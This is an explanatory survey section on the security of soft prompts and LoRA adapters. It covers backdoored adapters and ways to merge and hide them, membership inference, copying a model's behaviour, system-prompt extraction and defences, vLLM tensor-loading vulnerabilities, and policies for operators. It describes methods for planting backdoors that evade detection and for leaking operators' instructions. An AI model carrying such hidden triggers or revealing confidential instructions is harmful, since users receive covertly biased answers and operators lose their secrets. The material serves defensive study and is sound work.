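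In the classification experiments, the attacker has to get the trigger into the input. In an adapter for private use, the trigger can be something that users will mention on their own, such as a politician's name, so the attacker never has to contact the victim's system.

*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, measured how well merging works. The team tested two backdoors separately on Llama-2-7B with a mathematics adapter. One made the model speak badly of Joe Biden, and the other made it mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. They added the backdoor either by fine-tuning the adapter on data with 1% to 2% poisoned examples or by merging. GPT-3.5 scored how positive the answers about Biden were on a scale from 0 to 100.

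| Adapter | Maths accuracy | Positivity about Biden | Answers that mention Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Clean | 30.2% | 76.2 | 0% |
| Biden backdoor, fine-tuned | 29.3% | 31.8 | not reported |
| Biden backdoor, merged | 30.1% | 51.3 | not reported |
| Amazon backdoor, fine-tuned | 29.9% | not reported | 92.5% |
| Amazon backdoor, merged | 29.9% | not reported | 90% |

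Merging preserved the adapter's benefit and most of the Amazon backdoor, but it roughly halved the effect on answers about Biden. A backdoor that inserts a fixed word may survive merging more easily than one that changes the tone of a whole answer. The samples were probably small. All the reported Amazon rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of about 40 questions. With 40 questions, a measured rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate between 76% and 97%.

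### Why merging can work

A LoRA adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix. If the attacker adds the matrices of a useful adapter (B₁, A₁) to those of a backdoor adapter (B₂, A₂), the model receives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The first two terms are the changes that the two adapters were trained to make. The last two are untrained side effects that could damage both the useful skill and the backdoor. They are zero in any layer that only one adapter changes.

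This may help explain why the attack in *LoRATK* uses a backdoor adapter that changes only the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. The 2024 experiments gave another reason, since a backdoored maths adapter had most of its backdoor in its feed-forward part and most of its maths skill elsewhere. Removing the feed-forward part cut the share of answers mentioning Amazon from 92.5% to 35% and raised positivity about Biden from 31.8 to 68.7, while maths accuracy stayed at the level of the clean adapter.

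An operator could in principle use this result as a defence by deleting the feed-forward part of every adapter. But the result comes from one base model and one maths adapter, and other useful adapters may depend on those layers. The attacker could also move the backdoor. Liu and colleagues designed a variant of their attack to evade one targeted defence of this kind.

*JailbreakLoRA* argues that the two goals are not so easy to separate because they tend to interfere with each other during training, and that it remains difficult to add an attack to an adapter while keeping it good at several tasks. The 2024 experiments can't settle the question because they measured only one useful skill at a time for most of their attacks.

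Merging a backdoored adapter with a clean one doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. When Liu and colleagues merged a backdoored maths adapter with a clean coding adapter, 80% of the answers about OpenAI still mentioned Amazon. The figure was 55% when the coding adapter was the backdoored one. The backdoors also partly survived on a different base model, Llama-2-chat, which has the same structure as Llama-2-7B but has had safety training. There, the Amazon rate was 60% for the maths adapter and 15% for the coding adapter.

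### Poisoning an adapter without its training data

An attacker who wants to add a backdoor to a published adapter often cannot access its training data. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for this case, called CBA, which requires only the adapter's weights, its settings and the public description of its task.

CBA replaces the missing data by having a language model write inputs that suit the task and running them through the adapter being copied to get the outputs. To cover the adapter's full range of behaviour, it tracks the vector Ax, the short list of numbers that the adapter's first matrix passes to its second, and looks for inputs that activate parts of this vector that earlier inputs did not. It stops when new inputs no longer activate new parts.

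The attacker then trains a heavily poisoned adapter on this data and merges it with the original. Heavy poisoning makes the backdoor strong but damages normal behaviour. The merge therefore keeps the original values where they matter most for the task and uses the poisoned values elsewhere. The attacker can change the balance between the two to make the backdoor stronger or better hidden without retraining.

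The researchers tested CBA on six public adapters, including a chatbot, a medical question-answering model and one that removes personal details from text. They report high success rates and a false trigger rate 50% to 70% lower than with other attacks. A false trigger is an input that sets off the backdoor without containing the real trigger. Attackers want few false triggers because each one could reveal the backdoor.

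Chen and colleagues say that about 89% of the adapters they surveyed either came without training data or had been trained on public datasets. The need for CBA is smaller than that figure suggests, because an attacker can download a public dataset. Defenders can also train their own adapter on a public dataset instead of using a stranger's file, but not when the publisher has kept the data private.

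### What testing an adapter can find

Behavioural probing means running an adapter on many inputs and looking for strange outputs. It works only if one of the inputs sets off the backdoor. Suppose that a backdoor responds by accident to a share q of ordinary inputs. The chance that n independent tests will set it off at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a single test triggers the backdoor, is 1%, 100 tests have a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. If a better-hidden attack cuts q by 70%, to 0.3%, that chance falls to 26%, and the tester needs about 330 tests to reach 63% again. The tester must also recognise the output as wrong, which is easier with a threat or an insult than with a slightly biased answer.

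A reviewer has almost no chance of guessing the trigger if the attacker chose a meaningless string, because there are too many to try. Guessing is much more realistic when the trigger has to be something that ordinary users will type. The reviewer can then ask about well-known politicians, companies and products with and without the adapter, and compare the answers. Adapters are meant to change the model's answers, so some differences will be harmless, and a person has to judge which ones are.

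A defender who scans the weights does not need to guess the trigger. The finding about feed-forward layers suggests where to look in one kind of adapter, though harmless adapters can change those layers too. A scanner could instead learn the difference from known clean and backdoored adapters. Its measured detection rate would apply to attackers who use similar methods, but would be a poor guide to its performance against an adapter trained to evade it, as tests of LMSanitator show for base models. Chen and colleagues report that CBA was harder for existing defences to detect than earlier attacks.

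An operator who knows the trigger can weaken the backdoor with a second adapter. In the 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues trained an adapter on harmless answers to questions containing the trigger and merged it with the infected one. The share of answers mentioning Amazon fell from 92.5% to 75%, and positivity about Biden rose from 31.8 to 48.0. Doubling the training data improved the results but didn't remove either backdoor, so the operator would do better to delete the infected adapter.

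### Laboratory attacks and real cases

The success rates above come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. These rates show that the attacks can work, but they are not evidence that anyone has used a backdoored soft prompt or language-model adapter against a real victim. Liu and colleagues present their example of an adapter that smears political candidates as hypothetical.

In what Wei and colleagues call a real-world case study, LMSanitator found 11 of 12 backdoors in two models downloaded from Hugging Face. But the researchers who invented one of the attacks had published those models. The test shows that a public hub can host a poisoned model and that a scanner can find backdoors in it. The number of criminals who have tried this is unknown.

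A documented case would need a file that someone distributed without revealing the backdoor, a trigger that others could reproduce and, ideally, a system that had used the file. Malicious code hidden in a model file would not count, because it runs when a program loads the file and doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The lack of such a case would be weak evidence of safety. Many people run adapters on their own computers, where nobody else sees the output, and a user who gets one biased answer has little reason to suspect the adapter.

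## What a tuned prompt reveals about its owner

A company that tunes a soft prompt or adapter on private data can expose that data to its users. An outsider who checks how well the tuned model predicts a record can sometimes tell whether the company trained on it. The attack's measured success ranges from chance to near certainty, depending largely on what the attacker knows and how long the company trained. Outsiders can also copy the tuned behaviour by collecting the model's answers, and they can get most public applications to reveal their operators' instructions.

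### Testing whether a record was in the tuning data

Membership inference is a threat when a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive. If a hospital tunes an adapter on the notes of patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a person's note was used learns that person's diagnosis. The attacker must already have the note or a close guess at it, unlike an attacker who extracts a base model's training data.

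In the simplest method, the attacker guesses that a record was in the tuning data if its loss falls below some threshold, because tuning lowers the loss on those records. But a plain sentence such as "The film was great" has a low loss whether or not the model was tuned on it, and a strange record can have a high loss even after tuning.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for this difference in difficulty. The attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target, some with the record x in their tuning data and some without it. For the target's loss ℓ on x, the attacker then computes

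Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x in the tuning data) / p(ℓ | x not in the tuning data)

using the shadow models' losses to estimate both probabilities. Suppose that the target's loss on a strange record is 1.2. If shadow models trained on that record have losses near 1.1 and the others have losses near 2.5, the record was probably in the data. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), LiRA can require hundreds of shadow models per record.

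A correction that takes less compute subtracts the tuned model's loss on a record from the base model's loss on it. A large drop suggests that the owner trained on that record. This method requires only a copy of the base model and no shadow models.

### Measuring an attack's success

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a random record from the tuning data scores higher than a random record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all records, it can hide serious harm to a few people. An attack that identifies 10% of the tuning records with certainty and guesses at the rest has an AUC of only 0.55.

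The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is more informative. It is the share of tuning records that the attack finds when it wrongly flags, say, only 1% of other records. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the tuning data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack wrongly flags 99 records. If the true-positive rate is 52%, it also correctly flags 52, so about a third of the flagged records are from the tuning data. If the true-positive rate is 1%, it correctly flags only one, so just 1% of the flagged records are from the tuning data.

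An attack can have a high AUC and still find few members at a low false-positive rate. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026), a new attack on fine-tuned models had an average AUC of 0.839 over eleven datasets but found only 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The attack compares the tuned and base models on many short stretches of text and counts how often the tuned model predicts the text better. This keeps a few specialist terms from dominating the average, since tuning makes those terms easier to predict in every record.

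### Why the measurements disagree

Wen and colleagues tested soft prompts, LoRA and in-context examples for membership inference as well as backdoors. Their membership inference attacks on soft prompts and LoRA performed close to chance. Two later papers found more leakage. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran LiRA against soft prompts on RoBERTa-base, and *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a collection of attacks on LoRA. The table shows results without any privacy protection. Wen and colleagues' results are for DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topic labels.

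| Study | Method and model | Tuning records | What the attacker uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Soft prompt, GPT2-XL | 800 | Label and its probability | 1.1% of members at 1% false positives |
| Wen and colleagues | LoRA, GPT2-XL | 300 | Label and its probability | 1.0% of members at 1% false positives |
| Wen and colleagues | In-context examples, GPT2-XL | 4 | Label and its probability | 52.0% of members at 1% false positives |
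| Wang and colleagues | Soft prompt, RoBERTa-base | Probably about 67,000 | Eight shadow models | AUC 0.561 on film reviews |
| Ran and colleagues | LoRA, Llama-2-7B | 8,000 to 10,000 | Adapter weights and base model | AUC 0.721 to 0.775 on three datasets |

The figure of 67,000 is an inference from a privacy setting that Wang and colleagues matched to the size of each dataset.

In-context examples leaked so much partly because there were so few of them. With only four in the prompt, each has a large influence on the output, and the attack weakened when Wen and colleagues used eight. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) attacked GPT-3 prompts that held a single example and reached an AUC of 0.84.

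LoRA probably leaked more in Ran and colleagues' tests because their attacker knew more. Wen and colleagues' attacker saw only a label and its probability, while Ran and colleagues' attacker had the adapter file and could measure how well the model predicted every token of a record. The size of the tuning sets can't explain the difference, because Ran and colleagues' sets were more than 25 times as large as Wen and colleagues' 300 records.

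The choice of attack also mattered. On a set of chatbot conversations, a plain loss attack on LoRA reached an AUC of only 0.530. An attack that concentrates on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability reached 0.687, and comparing its score with the base model's raised the AUC to 0.721. Ran and colleagues say that Wen and colleagues used LiRA, but Wen and colleagues' paper describes a plain loss attack. Using that attack may have made LoRA look safer than it is.

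The success of an attack also depends on the amount of training. Wen and colleagues tuned soft prompts and LoRA to perform about as well as four in-context examples, which probably left little room for overfitting. Ran and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, and the best attack's AUC could approach 1 after ten.

These papers also use different measures, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the strongest earlier attacks reached an average AUC of 0.754 but found only 5.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The LoRA attacks in the table could have a similarly low true-positive rate.

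The more recent *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger leakage. It tuned Pythia-1B on six datasets and attacked the tuned models using only the loss and the public base model. The attack's AUC was 0.92 to 0.97 for prefix-tuning and 0.51 to 0.97 for LoRA. These results don't carry over directly to ordinary soft prompts, because its prefix-tuning trained 130 million parameters, over 600 times as many as a soft prompt of 100 vectors would have on that model.

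The evidence on soft prompts themselves is thin. The low figures come from older models and fairly weak attacks, and Wen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. These figures do not prove that a soft prompt hides its tuning data.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ:

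Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible outcomes. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The guarantee limits the true-positive rate of every membership attack to e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At a 1% false-positive rate, ε = 0.1 allows a true-positive rate of about 1.1% and ε = 1 allows about 2.7%. At ε = 8, where e^ε is about 2,981, the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

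Duan and colleagues introduced a method for training soft prompts with this guarantee, called PromptDPSGD. For each example i in a batch of B, the method computes the gradient gᵢ with respect to the soft prompt, shortens it if its length exceeds a limit c, and adds random noise to the total:

g = (1/B) · [Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, c/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

The limit keeps any one record from having a large influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

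In the tests by Wang and colleagues, training with ε = 8 lowered LiRA's AUC on film reviews from 0.561 to 0.526. That removed more than half of the attack's small advantage over guessing, although the formal guarantee at ε = 8 allows far more leakage. The next table shows the effect on accuracy when they trained soft prompts directly on Llama-2-7B.

| Task | No soft prompt | Ordinary soft prompt | Private soft prompt, ε = 8 |
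|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 78.7% | 94.8% | 90.6% |
| Tweets | 44.5% | 72.0% | 62.4% |
| News (AriseTV) | 76.6% | 93.5% | 83.7% |
| Opinions (MPQA) | 53.1% | 92.4% | 86.0% |

Privacy cost between 4 and 10 percentage points. On the news task, it cancelled more than half of the improvement that tuning had brought.

Differential privacy limits what the finished soft prompt reveals, but an owner who tunes it on a provider's servers still has to hand over the data. Wang and colleagues designed a method called POST to avoid this. The provider makes a small imitation of its model and sends it to the owner, who tunes a soft prompt on it locally. The owner returns only the soft prompt, and the provider uses public text to adapt it to the large model.

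The adaptation is necessary because soft prompts transfer badly between models. When the researchers used the small model's soft prompt on Llama-2-7B without changes, accuracy on film reviews was 55.3%, compared with 78.7% with no soft prompt. After adaptation it was 90.0%, or 89.9% for a soft prompt trained with ε = 8. The provider still sees every request that the owner later sends to the large model.

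Text prompts can have the same guarantee. Another method by Duan and colleagues prompts many copies of a model with different private examples and has them vote on labels for public text. The method adds noise to the votes and builds a new prompt from the labeled text. With GPT-3 and ε = 0.147, a far stronger guarantee than ε = 8, accuracy on SST-2 was 92.7%, compared with 95.2% without privacy. The loss may be larger on other tasks, since SST-2 was the task on which private soft prompts lost the least accuracy.

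Marek and colleagues warn that ε = 8 still leaves tuning data exposed and recommend values below 0.1. Their evidence comes mainly from a shadow-model attack, which reached an AUC of about 0.9 against prefix-tuning at ε = 8 when the tuning data resembled the base model's training data. But the same attack reached 0.55 to 0.63 against prefix-tuning at ε = 0.1, where the privacy guarantee should limit any attack to about 0.525. Either the guarantee did not hold or the attack relied partly on information from outside the tuned model.

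The shadow model may have helped the attack, because it was trained on another part of the same dataset. If that part included the records used as non-members, the attack could have used the shadow model to tell members from non-members. The AUC was only 0.50 to 0.57 for prefix-tuning and LoRA at ε = 8 when the public base model was the reference instead. This suggests that ε = 8 can offer considerable protection in practice, even though it guarantees very little.

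For LoRA, Ran and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the attacks' performance to roughly chance, but made the model worse and training 7 to 31 times slower. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step, had much smaller drawbacks. At a rate of 95%, it lowered the attacks' best AUC by up to 0.154 while the model performed about as well as before. Dropout doesn't guarantee privacy, so a better attack could undo the benefit.

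### Copying the tuned behaviour

An outsider can copy a tuned model's behaviour without obtaining its soft prompt or adapter. Wen and colleagues sent unlabelled texts to a tuned classifier, recorded the labels it returned and trained a LoRA adapter on those pairs. They assumed the attacker knows the base model and can use a copy of it. On DBPedia, with about 1,000 queries, the replica gave the same label as the target more than 80% of the time. This held for all three base models and every tuning method tested on the target.

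The attacker doesn't need texts from the owner's field. Wen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 2,000 texts for each task, and these usually worked about as well as real ones, and sometimes better on two tasks.

This result shows that copying takes only 1,000 queries, but the replica may have learned the task more than the target's particular behaviour. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of inputs, even if neither is a copy of the other. The owner needed fewer examples than the attacker, 300 for LoRA and 800 for the soft prompt, but those examples had to be labelled, so the attacker saves only the cost of labelling. That saving could be large in a field such as medicine, where experts have to write the labels. Classification results are weak evidence of how well the method would copy a chatbot.

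### Extracting an operator's instructions

In a prompt-leaking attack, a user gets an application to reveal its system prompt, the operator's written instructions. Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. On each platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications leaked their system prompts.

The researchers sent every query ten times. When they could not confirm a result with the developer, they counted it as a leak only if at least seven outputs agreed in meaning and two reviewers accepted the result. This makes it unlikely that they counted invented instructions as a leak, though a model could still invent the same plausible instructions repeatedly.

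In about 52% of the leaking applications, the developers had told the model to keep its instructions secret. All the leaked prompts described how the application works, which would help a competitor clone it. Developers' personal details appeared in 2.9% of them, and access secrets, such as keys to paid services, appeared in 1.6% (about 17 applications). One travel planner exposed the key to its map service. Two of the companies, Alibaba and Baidu, classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

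Soft prompts can help keep a system prompt secret because they contain no readable text for the model to repeat. PromptObfuscation replaces the written system prompt with a soft prompt trained to produce the same behaviour. SysVec uses vectors inside the model's layers instead. Yang and colleagues' method, AREA, keeps the written prompt and uses a soft prompt only to strengthen its secrecy instruction.

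In the successful attacks studied, the model gave more attention to the attacker's message than to the secrecy instruction, starting with the first word of its reply. AREA addresses this with training that rewards attention to that instruction, a fixed refusal when someone asks for the prompt, and unchanged answers to ordinary requests. Training takes about nine minutes per system prompt on one data-centre GPU. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with scores from 1 to 10 assigned by a language model.

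| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Written secrecy instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

Replacing the text of a detailed system prompt hid it slightly better but made the application noticeably worse, probably because a limited set of training examples can't cover everything the prompt controls.

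AREA held up less well against an attacker who kept revising the queries. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between the output and the real prompt rose to about 0.67, within the 0.61 to 0.75 range that other adaptive attacks had reached with no defence. Most of the leaked material was paraphrase. The test was deliberately harsh because the researchers picked the best queries by comparing the outputs with the real prompt, which an attacker doesn't have.

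Yang and colleagues also tried AREA in three working applications and report that it reduced leaks without harming normal use. However, the software behind those applications could not take vectors, so the team first converted the soft prompt into ordinary tokens, which makes the trial weak evidence for the soft prompt itself. Operators can limit the damage more simply by keeping keys and personal details out of the system prompt.

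## Flaws in the serving software and limits operators can set

A server that accepts soft prompts must unpack a file of numbers from an unknown sender before the model runs. A flaw in this step can crash the server and might let the sender run code on it. The developers of vLLM fixed one such flaw three times between November 2025 and July 2026. An operator who accepts only text avoids these flaws but loses some useful functions. Other precautions keep more of those functions, but there is little measured evidence of how well they work.

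### Why vectors are riskier to receive than text

When a caller sends text, they choose the words, but the server looks up the vectors in its own table, so the caller doesn't control the form of the data the model receives.

A caller who sends embeddings supplies a tensor, a table of numbers that can have any number of dimensions. The caller's program serialises the tensor, packing it into a sequence of bytes that also describes its shape, the type of its numbers and how they are stored. The server uses this description to rebuild the tensor. If the description is false and the server doesn't notice, the damage happens before the model has processed anything, so safety training and output filters can't prevent it.

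A soft prompt needs very little of this flexibility. For example, a soft prompt made of five vectors of 4,096 numbers is 20,480 numbers in a fixed order, so a server could accept only those numbers and count them. vLLM instead used a general loading function from PyTorch, the software library it is built on, which also reads kinds of tensor that soft prompts don't need.

### A write outside allocated memory

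CVE-2025-62164, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw involving sparse tensors. A sparse tensor lists only the nonzero values and their positions, which saves space when most values are zero. To use one, vLLM converts it to an ordinary table by reserving memory for the whole table and writing each listed value at its position.

Suppose the table has 20,480 places and the list contains a value for place 30,000. If the program checks positions, it will reject the tensor. Otherwise, it writes the value outside the reserved memory, possibly over data that another part of the program needs.

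OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), an advisory in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that vLLM lacked this check from version 0.10.2. A malformed tensor could crash the server and potentially let the attacker run code on it, though the advisory does not describe anyone running code this way. It rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10, assuming that the attacker has an ordinary user's access and can reach the server over a network. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation on 24 November 2025 but rated the possible technical impact as "total".

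vLLM already loaded these tensors in a restricted mode meant to keep files from running code. That mode did not help because the false positions are data, not code.

The two main advisories differ on when PyTorch stopped checking sparse tensors by default. The one from November 2025 attributes the change to PyTorch 2.8.0, which vLLM adopted in version 0.10.2, the first affected release. A later advisory dates the change to about PyTorch 2.0. Both could be right, since the November advisory refers to checks during loading and the later one to sparse tensor checks in general. If so, a routine upgrade removed a protection that vLLM relied on PyTorch to provide.

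Press coverage made the flaw sound somewhat worse than the advisory did. Underhill (2025), in *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution*, called it critical, a label the severity scale reserves for scores of 9 and above. He also wrote that an attacker needs no prior access, which is true only if the server accepts requests from anyone.

### Three repairs of the same weakness

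Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team found the flaw and reported it through coordinated disclosure, telling the affected party before the public. The advisory appeared on 20 November 2025 and listed version 0.11.1 as fixed. That version added an option that operators must switch on before the server accepts embeddings, as the security company Miggo explains in *CVE-2025-62164*, but it did not check the tensors.

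This protected operators who did not use embeddings, probably the large majority. Operators who switched the option on were as exposed as before, and worse off in one respect because the advisory had printed the vulnerable lines of code.

Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. vLLM had published its release notes by 20 December 2025, so operators who needed embeddings waited up to a month for the fix after the flaw became public. The notes mention only "additional protection" for the earlier CVE. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), published on 8 January 2026, calls the November fix insufficient because it left the root cause in place. It doesn't credit anyone with finding the problem. The release notes attribute the code change to the account wenqiglantz, a first-time contributor who may or may not have reported the problem.

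The January advisory had no CVE number of its own for more than five months. The security company VulnCheck supplied one on 20 June 2026, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Until then, a scanner that relied on CVE numbers could have marked versions 0.11.1 to 0.12.0 as safe even with embeddings switched on. NVD also lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server as affected, so the flaw reached companies that had never installed vLLM directly.

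The check later failed in a different way, through a flaw listed as CVE-2026-73557. PyTorch's setting for checking sparse tensors applies to the whole program, and vLLM switched it on before loading a tensor and restored the old value afterwards. When one chat request contained several sets of embeddings, vLLM loaded them at the same time, so one load could finish and switch the check off while another was still running. According to NixOS's *vLLM*, an entry in a Linux distribution's security tracker, the flaw affects versions from 0.20.2rc0 up to, but not including, 0.26.0, and only when embeddings are switched on.

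Another flaw, CVE-2026-55514, was unrelated to sparse tensors. It affected models that process images and video and use a method called M-RoPE to represent positions in their input. If a request to such a model contained only embeddings, an internal check failed and shut down the entire server instead of rejecting just that request. MITRE's *vLLM denial of service via prompt embeds on M-RoPE models* (2026) notes that any remote user allowed to use the Completions interface could cause this.

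The table shows that in each case a release with some form of fix was available when the flaw became public or within days afterward.

| Flaw | Public notice | Repair | Availability of the repair | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164: unchecked sparse tensors | 20 November 2025 | 0.11.1, which only turned embeddings off by default | Named in the advisory; press advised upgrading by 25 November | Fainaro and Levy, AXION |
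| The same flaw with embeddings on | 8 January 2026 | 0.13.0 | At least 19 days before the notice | No finder credited |
| CVE-2026-55514: requests with only embeddings | 6 July 2026 | 0.24.0 | The record linked to the release on the day it appeared | Uncertain |
| CVE-2026-73557: several sets loaded at once | 13 August 2026 | 0.26.0 | At least 19 days before the notice | No finder named by NixOS |

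It is uncertain who found the July flaw, because MITRE's record lists the discovery as unknown. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55999 · Vllm · Vllm* (2026) shows the account name Qthequartermasterman beside the flaw, apparently as a credit. An account with that name had earlier fixed a fault in vLLM's handling of prompt embeddings, so someone who worked on the feature may have reported the flaw.

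Severity scores are a poor way to compare these flaws. The January advisory kept its score of 8.8, but NIST, the US agency that runs NVD, later scored the same flaw 7.5 because it judged that only availability was at risk. The August flaw bypassed the same check and scored 6.3 on a newer version of the scale. The July crash scores 7.1 on the newer version and, in GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026), 6.5 on the older one. GitLab's entry also begins with leftover template text about attackers running arbitrary code, which this flaw does not allow.

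A published fix protects only operators who install it. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 25.11*, a ready-made package of the software, lists the affected version, 0.11.0. NVIDIA may have added the fix separately, so operators who use such a package should ask the supplier which fixes their package includes.

### Adapter files and loading at run time

An adapter can harm a server through its file format as well as through its effect on the model. Many older PyTorch files use pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, so a malicious adapter in this format may give an attacker control of the machine before the model generates any text.

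The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the raw numbers and a short description of each table. The loading program still has to check that the description matches the data, as the sparse tensor flaw shows. The format also does not make the numbers safe, because a backdoored adapter works just as well in safetensors.

Refusing pickle files from customers may not be enough, since the serving software can use pickle elsewhere. vLLM 0.26.0 replaced a storage library called diskcache so that it would no longer read saved data with pickle.

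Loading adapters while the server runs creates further risks. If a request can name an adapter for the server to download, the caller decides what the server loads and when. A list of permitted repositories limits the sources, but a publisher can replace a file after the operator has tested it. The operator can avoid loading the replacement by specifying an exact version or, better, by keeping a private copy of the file that passed the tests.

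Operators also need to limit the number of loaded adapters. The rank-8 adapter in the earlier size comparison takes 13 MB, so 1,000 adapters of that size would need 13 GB of memory, more than half of what an 11-billion-parameter model needs.

### When customers share a base model

A host can serve many customers with one copy of the base model by keeping their adapters separate from its weights. If customer 1 sends x₁ and customer 2 sends x₂, a layer computes

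y₁ = W₀x₁ + B₁A₁x₁ and y₂ = W₀x₂ + B₂A₂x₂

The server can calculate both W₀ terms in one batch and then add each customer's correction. Customer 2's adapter does not appear in the formula for y₁, so a backdoor in it does not affect customer 1's answers. A host that merges an adapter into W₀ loses this separation and needs a separate copy of the model for each customer.

The formula assumes that the software always matches the right adapter to each request. The software must also keep stored results separate for each adapter. Servers often save the internal vectors for the beginning of a prompt to reuse when another request begins the same way. Those vectors depend on the adapter, so reusing them for a customer with a different adapter would give wrong results and might reveal something about the first customer's adapter.

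Saved results can leak information even when the software handles them correctly. The server answers a prompt slightly faster if another customer has recently sent one with the same beginning. An attacker can therefore guess how another customer's prompt begins and check the guess by measuring the response time. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which researchers inferred other customers' prompts this way. Keeping a separate store for each customer prevents this leak, but customers then no longer save time on text they have in common.

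None of these measures helps much if an attacker can run code in the serving program. The program's memory holds the current prompts, the loaded adapters and any access keys, whoever they belong to. A crash also stops the service for everyone on the same server. Running each customer's model in its own process limits the damage from an attack or a crash, and using a dedicated machine limits it further. Both arrangements need more memory for the extra copies of the base model.

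Researchers have paid little attention to this area. Of the 120 studies in the review by Zhou and colleagues, 44.2% concerned how models behave. Sixteen studies (13.3%) concerned service integrity (whether customers get the model they pay for), availability and cost, or accountability.

### Four policies for operators

The table lists four policies in order of how much lasting influence they give outsiders over the model. This order does not strictly match their risk, because a provider that does the training can at least read the training examples, while one that receives a finished adapter cannot.

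| Policy | Attacks it stops | Attacks that remain | Function lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Embedding attacks, flaws in tensor loading, hostile uploads | Hostile text, prompt leaking, flaws in text handling | Customers' soft prompts and adapters, image embeddings |
| Embeddings from authenticated users | The same attacks by anonymous callers, and hostile uploads | Attacks by customers or with stolen keys | Open access to embeddings, customers' adapters |
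| Reviewed adapters | Files that run code, files changed after review, faults that tests reveal | Backdoors with secret triggers, subtle bias | Immediate uploads, automatic downloads |
| Tuning by the provider | Hostile adapter files | Harmful or poisoned examples, accidental loss of safety training, leaks of tuning data | Customers' control over training, private adapters trained elsewhere |

#### Text only

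Of the limits operators can set, refusing prompt embeddings has the best-supported benefit, because a caller can't use vectors if the server never reads them. vLLM has refused prompt embeddings by default since version 0.11.1.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) describes a flaw in which image embeddings of the wrong shape crashed the server, even if the model was not meant to accept image embeddings. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) suggests blocking all input except text as a workaround, but notes that this defeats the purpose of a multimodal model.

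The measured benefit against data extraction is modest, because text prefixes alone already extracted many passages in Ozdayi and colleagues' tests. Text attacks on safety training also work, though they take more computing power than embedding attacks. Text handling can have its own flaws. The release that fixed the August bypass also limited the number of prompts per request and the time allowed for a step that processes search patterns.

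#### Embeddings from authenticated users

With authentication, the server accepts vectors only from callers with a valid key. The operator can then limit how often each customer sends them, trace an attack to an account and close that account. The OSV entry on image embeddings also recommends keys for trusted users.

Neither source measured how many attacks this prevents. It has limits, because any authorised user could cause the July crash and the 2025 flaw required only ordinary access. A company whose only users are its own staff has far more reason to trust them than a service that gives a key to anyone who pays.

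Underhill recommends further precautions, including filtering embeddings before they reach vLLM, running the server with few privileges, isolating it from other systems and watching for crashes. These precautions are sensible but untested. A filter that rebuilds the tensor with the same loading function may have the same flaw. It would be safer to accept only a simple list of numbers with a fixed length and type.

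Such a filter can reject a malformed tensor but not a hostile soft prompt, whose vectors are perfectly valid numbers.

#### Reviewed adapters

Operators who review adapters should first accept only safetensors files, check the shape of every matrix, and limit the rank and total size. They should then run the model with and without the adapter on the same inputs, including harmful requests that the base model refuses, private strings that it must not reveal, and ordinary tasks from the customer's field.

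The size of the test limits what a clean result can show. If 300 inputs produce no bad output, the true rate on inputs of that kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This estimate does not cover backdoors with secret triggers, which even scanners built to find them can miss. The operator should repeat the tests after every change to the adapter or base model, because safety behaviour depends on both.

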